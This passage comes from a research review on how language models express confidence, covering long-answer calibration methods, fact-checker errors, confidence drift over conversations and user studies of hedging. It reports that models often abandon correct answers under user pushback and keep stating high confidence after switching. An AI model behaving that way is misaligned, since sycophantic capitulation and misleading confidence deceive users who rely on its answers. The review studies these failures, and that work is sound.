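The gains in accuracy are large, but the confidence scores are still not very good. An AUROC of 0.667 means that a false claim gets a higher score than a true one about a third of the time. CURE's Brier score on FactBench was 0.195 (lower is better), while a model that gave every claim a confidence of 84.4%, the average accuracy, would score about 0.132. On biographies, CURE's ECE was 0.189, worse than the original model's 0.124.

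Liu and Wang separated the stages because rewarding accuracy and calibration together had made the model overconfident, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims became true, so high confidence was nearly always rewarded. Comparing whole replies was also a problem because two biographies of the same person contain different claims. The difference between their rewards depends mainly on which claims are true, which obscures the effect of well-chosen confidence levels. Comparing replies with identical claims avoids this problem.

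Combined training did not fail completely, though. With a reward that gave false claims more weight, it had an ECE of 0.143 and a Brier score of 0.188 on FactBench, about the same as CURE. CURE was better mainly at separating true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.667 compared with 0.621.

LoVeC's results also suggest that reinforcement learning can teach models to state their confidence in long answers. Liu and Wang used it to reward calibration alone, and AUROC still reached only 0.602. The results might differ because LoVeC penalizes confident errors more harshly, or because the models and data were different, but no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

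### Judging a text by what its reader would predict

A long answer can express confidence without giving a number for each claim. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a whole text by its effect on readers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated predictions about related questions. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient has condition A with 60% confidence, "though B or C are also possibilities", can weigh treatments accordingly, which the doctor couldn't do if the text named only A.

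The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two steps, using trivia questions turned into requests for a paragraph on the topic. In the first step, the model wrote many paragraphs for each request, and a stronger model merged them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph stated 90% confidence in Alt-J and 5% in Blur. The researchers then trained Llama on the merged paragraphs, which taught it to report its own consistency, much as Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does for short answers.

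In the second step, the model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. This is a proper scoring rule, like the penalty used in pretraining, so the model does best when its paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities.

Training with this method doesn't depend on a fact-checker, because the reward needs only a question with a known answer. Most of the extra computation happens during training, since the finished model writes one paragraph in the usual way.

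The trained model was much better calibrated than versions trained only for accuracy, and at least as accurate. This held for simulated and human readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment tested the information in the text, not how people would use it in everyday life.

The researchers also asked for biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not been trained on. Measured claim by claim, its calibration was again better than that of the versions trained for accuracy. Accuracy rose as well, but the researchers attribute this partly to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Stated uncertainty can also leave out the right answer. In its biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One designer from South Africa, the model wrote, "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland."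 A reader would see that the model was unsure but would have no reason to consider South Africa.

Deliberately being less specific can be useful, and *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes it for the uncertain parts of long answers. An assistant that doubts an exact birth date could give only the decade, which it may know well. But this needs some limit, since a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by saying very little.

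### Errors in the fact-checker

A small audit shows how much an automatic fact-checker can distort these results. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 of the 100 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and found that 15 of the labels were wrong.

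After the corrections, 83 claims were supported, five were false, and Wikipedia had too little evidence to settle the other 12. DeepSeek Flash's average confidence was 92% on the supported claims and 83% on the false ones, with an AUROC of 0.884. That is encouraging for a model with no special training, but five errors are too few for a reliable estimate. The original labels would have made the model look much more overconfident than it was. The hand check covered only claims that the fact-checker had marked as contradicted, so some "supported" labels may still be wrong.

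Such mistakes can also affect training. Liu and Wang used the same fact-checker, VeriScore, to correct confidence levels in the training examples and to measure the finished model's accuracy. If VeriScore systematically misjudges some kind of claim, the model could learn the same bias and get a better score for it. Their training also moves confidence toward 50% when the evidence is inconclusive. This could teach a model to express doubt about true facts about obscure people because there is little about them online.

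Zhang and colleagues found that the fact-checker used in training doesn't have to be large. When they replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker with a copy of the model they were training, the preference-tuned version of LoVeC did slightly worse but still beat LUQ.

### Why the assistant is unsure

A percentage leaves out the reason for the doubt, and different reasons call for different responses.

| Source of doubt | Example | Suitable response |
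|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Which football club was the first to win the European Cup, Cup Winners' Cup and UEFA Cup? | "Probably Juventus, but check this", or a search |
| Unclear question | Which club was the first to win all three of those tournaments? | "Which three tournaments do you mean?" |
| Several right answers | Name a club that has won the European Cup. | Any correct club, with no hedge |
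| Conflicting evidence | Does changing coach in mid-season improve results? | "Studies disagree", with what each side found |
| Disagreement over values | Should there be a limit on what clubs can spend? | "That depends on whether you care more about fair competition or owners' freedom" |

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested the first three situations with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set has a question with one right answer, a version with several right answers, and a version too vague to answer. The researchers asked models to answer and then give the probability that the answer was right.

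Stated confidence worked best when missing knowledge was the only problem. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on questions with one right answer, but only 0.625 on questions with several. When the researchers mixed the single-answer questions with the vague ones and counted any definite answer to a vague question as wrong, the AUROC was 0.662. The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern on a different measure of how well confidence identifies bad answers, where 1 means perfect ordering and 0 means random. GPT-5.6 scored 0.478 on single-answer questions, 0.209 on questions with several answers, and 0.387 on the mixed set.

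Agreement between repeated answers can also be a misleading measure of confidence. If a question has five equally good answers and a model chooses among them at random, two of its replies will match only 20% of the time, even though it is always right. If a question is vague, the model may instead settle on one meaning and give the same answer each time, so it appears certain.

Four of the five models in the main experiment asked for clarification on less than 1% of the vague questions, and the fifth did so on 3.5%. But the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and provide "only the answer", which probably discouraged them from asking, so models may ask more often in ordinary use.

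*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) finds that models are bad at identifying why they are unsure. They tend to call the question ambiguous and seldom say that they lack the ability to answer. Separate information about whether a question is ambiguous does help predict errors. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), combining this information with standard uncertainty measures gave an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA, but the method may need training questions already labeled as ambiguous or clear.

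Some evidence suggests that models distinguish these kinds of doubt internally. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations on pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty but didn't name it. When they translated the differences into words, prompts with conflicting evidence produced "controversial" and "contentious", while prompts with missing information produced "cannot" and "unable". This could eventually help an assistant explain its doubts, but the researchers examined only the model's activations and did not test whether its replies gave the right reason.

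### Advice, summaries and creative work

Many requests combine claims that can be right or wrong with judgments that can't. Suppose a user asks whether to choose a fixed-rate mortgage. The assistant can state its confidence about the early repayment fee and give a probability that interest rates will fall within two years, which can be checked later. But "I am 70% sure you should fix" has no clear meaning, because the best choice depends partly on how much the user would mind a higher payment. It would be more useful to say, "If a higher payment would be hard to afford, a fixed rate is safer."

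Contested questions need a similar separation, between factual claims and value judgments. An assistant can be 90% sure what effect a policy had but have no probability to give for whether the policy is fair. It could estimate what share of people think the policy is fair, and a survey could test that estimate. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) pursues the related goal of making a model's uncertainty on subjective questions reflect how much people disagree. Such figures need clear labels, because "60%" could mean either that 60% of people hold a view or that the view is 60% likely to be true.

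A reader of a summary may want to know whether it matches the original document, whether the document is right, and whether anything important is missing. An assistant could compare each sentence of the summary with the document and state how confident it is that they match. Checking whether the document is right requires outside evidence, so wording such as "according to the report" is safer than repeating a claim as fact. Whether an omission is important depends on what the reader needs the summary for.

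Most of a poem or story makes no claims about the world, so hedging it would serve no purpose. Confidence matters only for the factual parts, such as whether a railway in a historical novel existed when the story is set.

### Tests on real chat requests

Two of the tests come close to everyday use. FactBench, the main test for CURE, is what its creators call an "in-the-wild" test of factual accuracy. WildHallu takes its topics from real conversations, but its requests come from researchers. Both tests score only factual claims.

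The researchers acknowledge that their studies leave out many tasks and subjects. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending LoVeC to code, translation and creative writing, and to law, healthcare and finance. Meyer and colleagues did not cover subjective advice, creative writing or facts that change over time. *Why Don't You Know?* uses only short factual questions in English. The models specially trained for long answers had 4 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading assistants.

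Even a simple request can combine several of these cases. A plan for a weekend in Lisbon might include museum opening hours, a guess about the weather and a judgment about which neighborhood the user would enjoy. The experiments on long answers could score the opening hours, but none measured whether an assistant expresses a suitable kind of doubt about each part.

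## Does stated confidence stay accurate through a conversation?

Stated confidence often becomes less accurate after the first answer. When a user objects, models abandon many right answers, and the percentages they state give little indication of this. Web search makes answers more accurate, but it made a small model more confident in its remaining errors. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Newer assistants vary widely in how often they give in to objections, and in one test their average stated confidence hardly changed even when many of their answers did.

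### When the user objects

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small models short factual questions and then challenged whatever they answered. The challenges ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to "That is a stupid response!", and some suggested a different answer. The researchers calculated expected calibration error (ECE) for each turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error in confidence based on token probabilities rose by about 20, 14 and 10 points on three sets of questions. The table gives the error in stated confidence before and after the first challenge.

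| Model | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | SciQ, before | SciQ, after | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The error grew in eight of the nine cases. It can grow even when a model's stated confidence stays the same. If a model states 87% both times while its accuracy falls from 65% to 45%, its error rises from 22 to 42 points, which is the size of the change for Llama on TriviaQA. The setup may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers told the models to reply in one to four words, so a model could not defend its answer or explain why it had changed it.

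Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, got the opposite result with one of the same models, Qwen2.5 7B, also on TriviaQA. When a user called the model's answer wrong and suggested another wrong one, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while the ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.23 to 0.41. Even so, the model still understated its accuracy by about as much on average. It stated 28% confidence when 59% of its answers were right before the pushback, and 10% when 44% were right afterward. The two studies asked for confidence in different ways, which may explain why they disagree.

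### The suggested answer matters most

Tran also varied the user's message while keeping the first answers the same. Of 200 first answers, 119 were right and 81 were wrong.

| User's message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −10 points |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −10 points |
| Objects, with no alternative | 12 | 71 | −16 points |
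| Suggests the right answer | 57 | 10 | −8 points |
| Objects and suggests the right answer | 65 | 15 | −15 points |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | −14 points |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −17 points |

The model adopted many of the answers that the user supplied, right or wrong. When the user simply objected, the model abandoned right answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a 2026 study, pushback similarly overturned about 42% of right answers and corrected only about 13% of wrong ones. Some imbalance is expected, since a model that abandons a right answer can switch to any of many wrong ones.

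Stated confidence did not reflect any of this. It fell even when the user agreed, and it fell by 15 points when the user's correction raised accuracy from 60% to 85%. But Phi-4, another small model, became more confident after all four of the main messages.

None of the 81 errors disappeared when Tran asked the model the same question in a fresh chat, so asking again is a poor way to check an answer. Inviting the model to abstain worked better. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had answered wrong, but it also abstained on 62% of those it had answered correctly.

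### Sycophancy and reasonable doubt

A model may give in to a user out of sycophancy (deference to the user's view) or because it was unsure to begin with, which can be reasonable. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separates the two by first measuring how often models switch answers when they are certain. GPT-5.4 switched about 16 percentage points more often on business and economics questions when it was uncertain than when it was certain. For Llama 3.3 70B, the increase was as high as 70 points.

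How far should an objection move a model? Suppose it has confidence $p$ in one of two options, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the other. Its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

With $p=0.8$ and $a=0.7$, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions about the latitudes of cities and a fictitious adviser whose accuracy they stated. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In the example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, low enough for it to switch answers.

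In a normal chat, the model can see its first answer. Seeing it had the opposite effect, raising confidence by about 21 points when the adviser offered no new information, much like the ownership bias described earlier. When the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly canceled, leaving the model about 9 points overconfident. Kumaran and colleagues measured token probabilities, so the percentages a model states may behave differently.

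Some evidence suggests that falling stated confidence can warn that a model is about to change its answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 during several rounds of persuasion, and the ratings fell gradually before an answer changed. But with some kinds of persuasion, GPT-4o mini gave in much more often when it had to rate its confidence, so asking for a rating also changed the behavior being studied.

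### A probe trained on conversations

Zhang, Li and colleagues' remedy, MTCal, trains a small network to estimate confidence from the model's activations. They group the replies from each turn by token probability and calculate the share of correct answers in each group. If 40% of a group's second-turn replies are correct, the target for every reply in that group is 40%. They train the network to match these targets without changing the language model.

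After the first challenge, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.09 for all three models on all three question sets. The probe worked well on subjects outside its training data too. In one conversation about the first Lancastrian king, the probe's confidence estimate rose from 65% to 75% as the model kept its correct answer, "Henry IV", and fell to 44% when the model switched to "Henry of Grosmont".

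The probe seems to correct the level of confidence more than it helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on TriviaQA, its Brier score over all turns was 0.200, compared with 0.222 for unadjusted token probabilities (lower is better). Users don't see the probe's confidence estimate unless the developer displays it or trains the model to state it.

The researchers instead used the probe to choose the words of the reply, favoring answers with high confidence at the first or current turn. This kept accuracy fairly stable through repeated challenges but slowed replies. None of the challenges was designed to supply the right answer, so the test doesn't show whether the method would also make a model resist a valid correction.

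### Follow-up questions without an objection

Confidence might also drift when the user expresses no view and the model builds on its own earlier answers. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered five factual, five technical and five open-ended questions, with four neutral follow-ups after each answer, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" As a control, the models answered the same questions five times in fresh chats.

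Claude's average stated confidence fell by 3.2 points over the five turns, almost entirely because of a 9.4-point fall on open-ended questions. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, changes too small to distinguish from chance. No model's stated confidence changed on factual questions.

The study's calibration figures are much less convincing. GPT-5.2's calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.36 to 0.63, but its confidence barely changed, so nearly all of the rise must come from how the study scored its answers. In the control, Gemini's ECE fell from 0.33 to almost zero when it answered the same questions again. Harshavardhan calls this natural improvement, but nothing carries over from one fresh chat to the next. Scoring is again the likelier cause, especially since a third of the questions had no single right answer.

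Stated confidence should rise when a user supplies useful information, so drift is not always a fault. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models guess a city or an object from a growing list of clues. Stated confidence was far too high throughout. Llama 3.1 70B guessed the city correctly only 19% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 66 points.

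To check whether models responded to the clues or just to the length of the conversation, the researchers replaced some clues with an empty exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes."). Llama's stated confidence rose from 71% to 74% after the empty exchange and to 84% after a real clue, so it did respond to the clues. Qwen2.5 7B's confidence, however, fell from 69% to 60% after a real clue. For Llama, the average gap shrank to 5 points when the researchers instead asked whether the clues so far left only one possible answer and read the token probability of "true". That probability is also internal, and it was less accurate for the other models.

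### Newer assistants under pressure

The best evidence on newer assistants comes from *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), which tested how often ten of them abandoned a correct answer about a computer-generated image after the user asserted something false. On the simplest questions, Grok 4.6 did so 2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 20%. On the hardest, which asked what would happen if the scene changed, the rates were 26% and 53%. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned correct answers about 70% of the time on both kinds of question. Larger or more expensive models are not necessarily better at keeping correct answers, but some models abandon them less often than the small ones do.

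The researchers report only the model's answers for the test of user pushback. They report its stated confidence for a related test, in which three invented "peers" unanimously contradicted the model's first answer.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 97% | 68% | 67% |
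| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 83% | 95% | 96% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 83% | 75% | 74% |

The peers were right whenever the model had been wrong, so the averages mix answers that improved with answers that got worse. Confidence could have risen for one group and fallen for the other. But in one example from the paper, a model stated 99% confidence in a right answer and 99% again after abandoning it. A user who saw only the second number couldn't tell that the model had changed its answer.

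GPT-5.6 Sol also lost 13% of its right answers when the researchers asked for its final answer with no peers involved. Subtracting that leaves about 12 percentage points due to the peers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and results from conversations about diagrams may not apply to other subjects, such as tax bills.

### Answers based on web search

Search can supply knowledge a model lacks, but the model then has to judge what it has found. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared search with a tool that runs code, using Qwen2.5 3B. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong under all three conditions.

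| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Training the model to search raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 16% to 43%, so users would be better off overall, although the remaining errors would be stated more confidently. The researchers suggest that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats the page it finds as support for its answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

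They first tried the RLCR reward. It gave low calibration error, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22%. Under that reward, right and wrong answers given at 0% confidence both earn nothing, so a model that always states 0% gains nothing by being right. Their own reward for stated confidence $s$ keeps the two apart:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-s)^2\bigr) & \text{if right}\\-\beta_2s^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

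A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If the two $\beta$ values are equal, the model still does best by stating its true chance of being right. On SimpleQA Verified, the new reward cut ECE from 0.61 to 0.19 for the 3B model and from 0.44 to 0.15 for a 7B model, with slightly higher accuracy. In these tests, the models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but calibration reportedly also improved with live web results.

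Conflicting sources can make a model's confidence less accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave small models one passage that supported the right answer and two that supported a wrong one. Calibration was much worse than with the correct passage alone, but average confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages even raised the models' confidence.

The NOVA method has a model judge whether each passage is useful and whether the passages conflict before it answers and states its confidence. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 such examples reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 10.9 points on familiar data and 8.0 on unfamiliar data. When sources conflict, however, NOVA has the model fall back on what it already knows, which is questionable for everyday use. If the question is about this week's train strike, the model's own knowledge may be the least reliable source,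 and telling the user that the pages disagree would be more helpful.

Retrieved text can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In Tran's experiments on four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected about 70% of persistent errors. A retrieved sentence without the right answer corrected at most 16% of them and overturned up to 70% of right answers, depending on the model.

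The effects may be a different size in current assistants, which are much better at finding and reading sources than these models. Current assistants may still be overconfident, since *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both overconfident when they answered from evidence.

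## Do users understand and act on stated confidence?

Users respond to stated confidence, and hedges can stop them from accepting some wrong answers. But the effects are often small, and people disagree about what "85% confident" or "likely" means. Doubting an answer also doesn't help much if the user has no way to find a better one. Most of the experiments used prewritten replies, many from models that are now old. These limitations matter less here than in earlier sections because the experiments test how readers respond.

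### What people assume when there is no warning

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants, who saw only the text, scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. They also overestimated how often the models were right.

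The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose when the wording was more certain, as it should. It also rose when explanations were longer, even though the extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation could therefore weaken the effect of a hedge.

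A friendly manner has a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a chatbot a health question and received false information. People found the chatbot more credible when it was more conversational, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

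Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely even more on an answer that doesn't state any level of confidence than on one that claims certainty. An assistant that rarely hedges therefore in effect presents its answers as certain.

### Confidence ratings on 5,151 screens

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied confidence ratings through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more. In the survey, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, and 59% said the same of everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, so an assistant would probably have to volunteer this information.

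In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot gave either a right or a wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a block's acceleration or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one.

Some participants saw the answer alone. Others saw it with source icons, a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same rating in a more prominent speech bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Another group saw source icons with either a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

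People rated how accurate answers seemed on a five-point scale. Answers with high confidence ratings averaged 3.77 and those with low ratings averaged 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence ratings, which carried no information, influenced people about as much as whether the answers were right.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. People don't need an indicator when they already know whether an answer is right. But most users have to decide whether to rely on an answer before they know that, so confidence ratings may still be useful.

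Confident errors seemed to do the most harm to trust. One interviewee said that a wrong answer given with high confidence would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, trust fell after the reveal by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. These averages include both right and wrong answers. Some of the difference may also arise because people who trust an answer more at first have more trust to lose.

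Participants were more skeptical of the medical answers than of the others, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators also worked less well on medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between confidence level and topic.

The experiment may understate what confidence ratings can do. Participants made no decision based on the answer. Each also saw only one example, so they couldn't learn whether the ratings were reliable.

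### What does "85% confident" mean?

The interviews suggest that people can read the same confidence percentage in different ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who thinks 85% means the chatbot has already checked its answer will probably check less than someone who expects 15 wrong answers in every 100. The interviews covered only eight people, all under 30, so they can't establish how common each reading is.

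Words leave even more room for disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews that found that each person interprets a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but that interpretations vary from person to person. One person might take it to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Some studies dispute that individuals are even this consistent, because the same person may interpret a word differently in another context.

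*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that, on average, people took "very likely" to mean 84% and "rare" to mean 10%, though interpretations of both varied widely.

Official definitions of "likely" differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO. The IPCC uses "very likely" for 90% or more, which is higher than the average interpretation in the health studies. Readers generally underestimate high probabilities in this way and overestimate low ones, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Giving people the IPCC's conversion table helped only slightly.

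Misread confidence words are a real problem but a smaller one than severe overconfidence, at least on average. If an assistant says "likely" when it has a 75% chance of being right, and a reader takes that as 60% or 90%, the 15-point misreading adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to the reader's expected Brier score. An assistant that is 35 points overconfident adds about 0.12. A misreading could still change a decision when the reader is close to the point of acting.

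Developers could reduce the ambiguity by having assistants use fewer expressions of confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites evidence that people agree well enough on the meaning of five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", to build standard scales from them. Limiting the expressions conflicts somewhat with efforts to vary hedges, such as RLMF's rewriting step.

Models also don't always use these words as people do. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings each. They found that models often use words such as "possible" when they are more certain than a human reader would assume. Even so, converting the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into the human probabilities identified wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight tests. Their method,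 VOCAL, instead learns a probability for each expression from how often the model is right when using it. This helps software that processes the replies, but a person will still read "possible" in its ordinary sense.

### The same hedge in another language

Rathi and colleagues tested bilingual people with hard geography questions, half in English and half in French, German or Japanese. For each question, participants saw only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

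People relied on firmly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The same people also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge more routinely, which makes a hedge a weaker sign of doubt.

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't make its users safer. On a separate set of exam questions, 11% of its firmly worded answers in English were wrong, compared with 15% in Japanese. The researchers multiplied these error rates by how often people relied on firm wording, and estimated that users would accept a wrong answer in about 7% of firmly worded English replies and 12% of Japanese ones. A developer who tested hedges only on English speakers would underestimate the risk.

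### From doubt to better decisions

When people have no other information about an answer, its wording can have a very large effect on whether they rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The effect is far larger than in Warren and colleagues' experiment, probably because participants in that experiment could read the whole answer and judge it for themselves.

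Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges improve decisions when people can also check the answer. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, with answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web or open the sources the AI cited. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The table shows how often participants reached the right answer and how much they wanted to use the system.

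| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Wish to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, general hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about 9 points, mostly by making them less likely to accept wrong answers. The smaller gain from general hedges was not statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, but that reflects the AI being wrong half the time more than any effect of hedging.

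The researchers placed these hedges at random, so they carried no information about whether an answer was correct. The hedges seem to have helped partly by making people more careful in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were still right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. When the wrong answer had a hedge, the first-person group was right 52% of the time.

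When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from about 93% to 89%. Taking all these figures at face value, moving every hedge onto a wrong answer would have raised overall accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. But people might respond more strongly once they had learned that the hedges were reliable, and participants couldn't learn that in this experiment.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose hedges reflect its confidence by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's token probabilities. Participants' estimates of the model's accuracy were then better calibrated, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

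This seems to be because participants had no other source to consult. The questions required expert knowledge, and participants were supposed to use only what they knew and what the model had written. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people could look things up. A warning is therefore most useful when it comes with a practical way to check the answer.

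### Do users prefer decisive answers?

A common objection to hedging is that users will like the assistant less. Kim and colleagues' results give this some support, because the hedges that helped people most also made them less willing to use the system. One participant called its answers "very non-committal". But general hedges did not make people less willing to use it, so the wording matters. The AI hedged half its answers at random, and people might better tolerate an assistant that hedged less often and for good reason.

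Preference training could reinforce a taste for decisive answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that it may teach models to write overly convincing explanations, because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. Reward models' bias toward high stated confidence is consistent with this, although their scores only indirectly measure what users want.

People may also feel differently once they find out an answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues' interviewees often said that a low-confidence warning would prepare them for a mistake and make it less disappointing. Someone may prefer a confident reply when rating it right after reading it, then regret relying on it a week later. The experiments described here didn't follow users beyond a single session, so they can't show which feeling would decide whether people kept using an assistant.

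Hedging only the doubtful claim, as Yona and colleagues suggest, might make hedges less off-putting. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested a related idea with 192 people answering difficult medical questions. Participants saw the same AI answers with no sign of uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, scores for separate steps in the argument, or shading on individual words.

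Marking confidence more precisely didn't make people more careful. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more often. When separate steps had scores, people searched the web or opened the provided links less often. A single score for the whole answer didn't increase agreement, but it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

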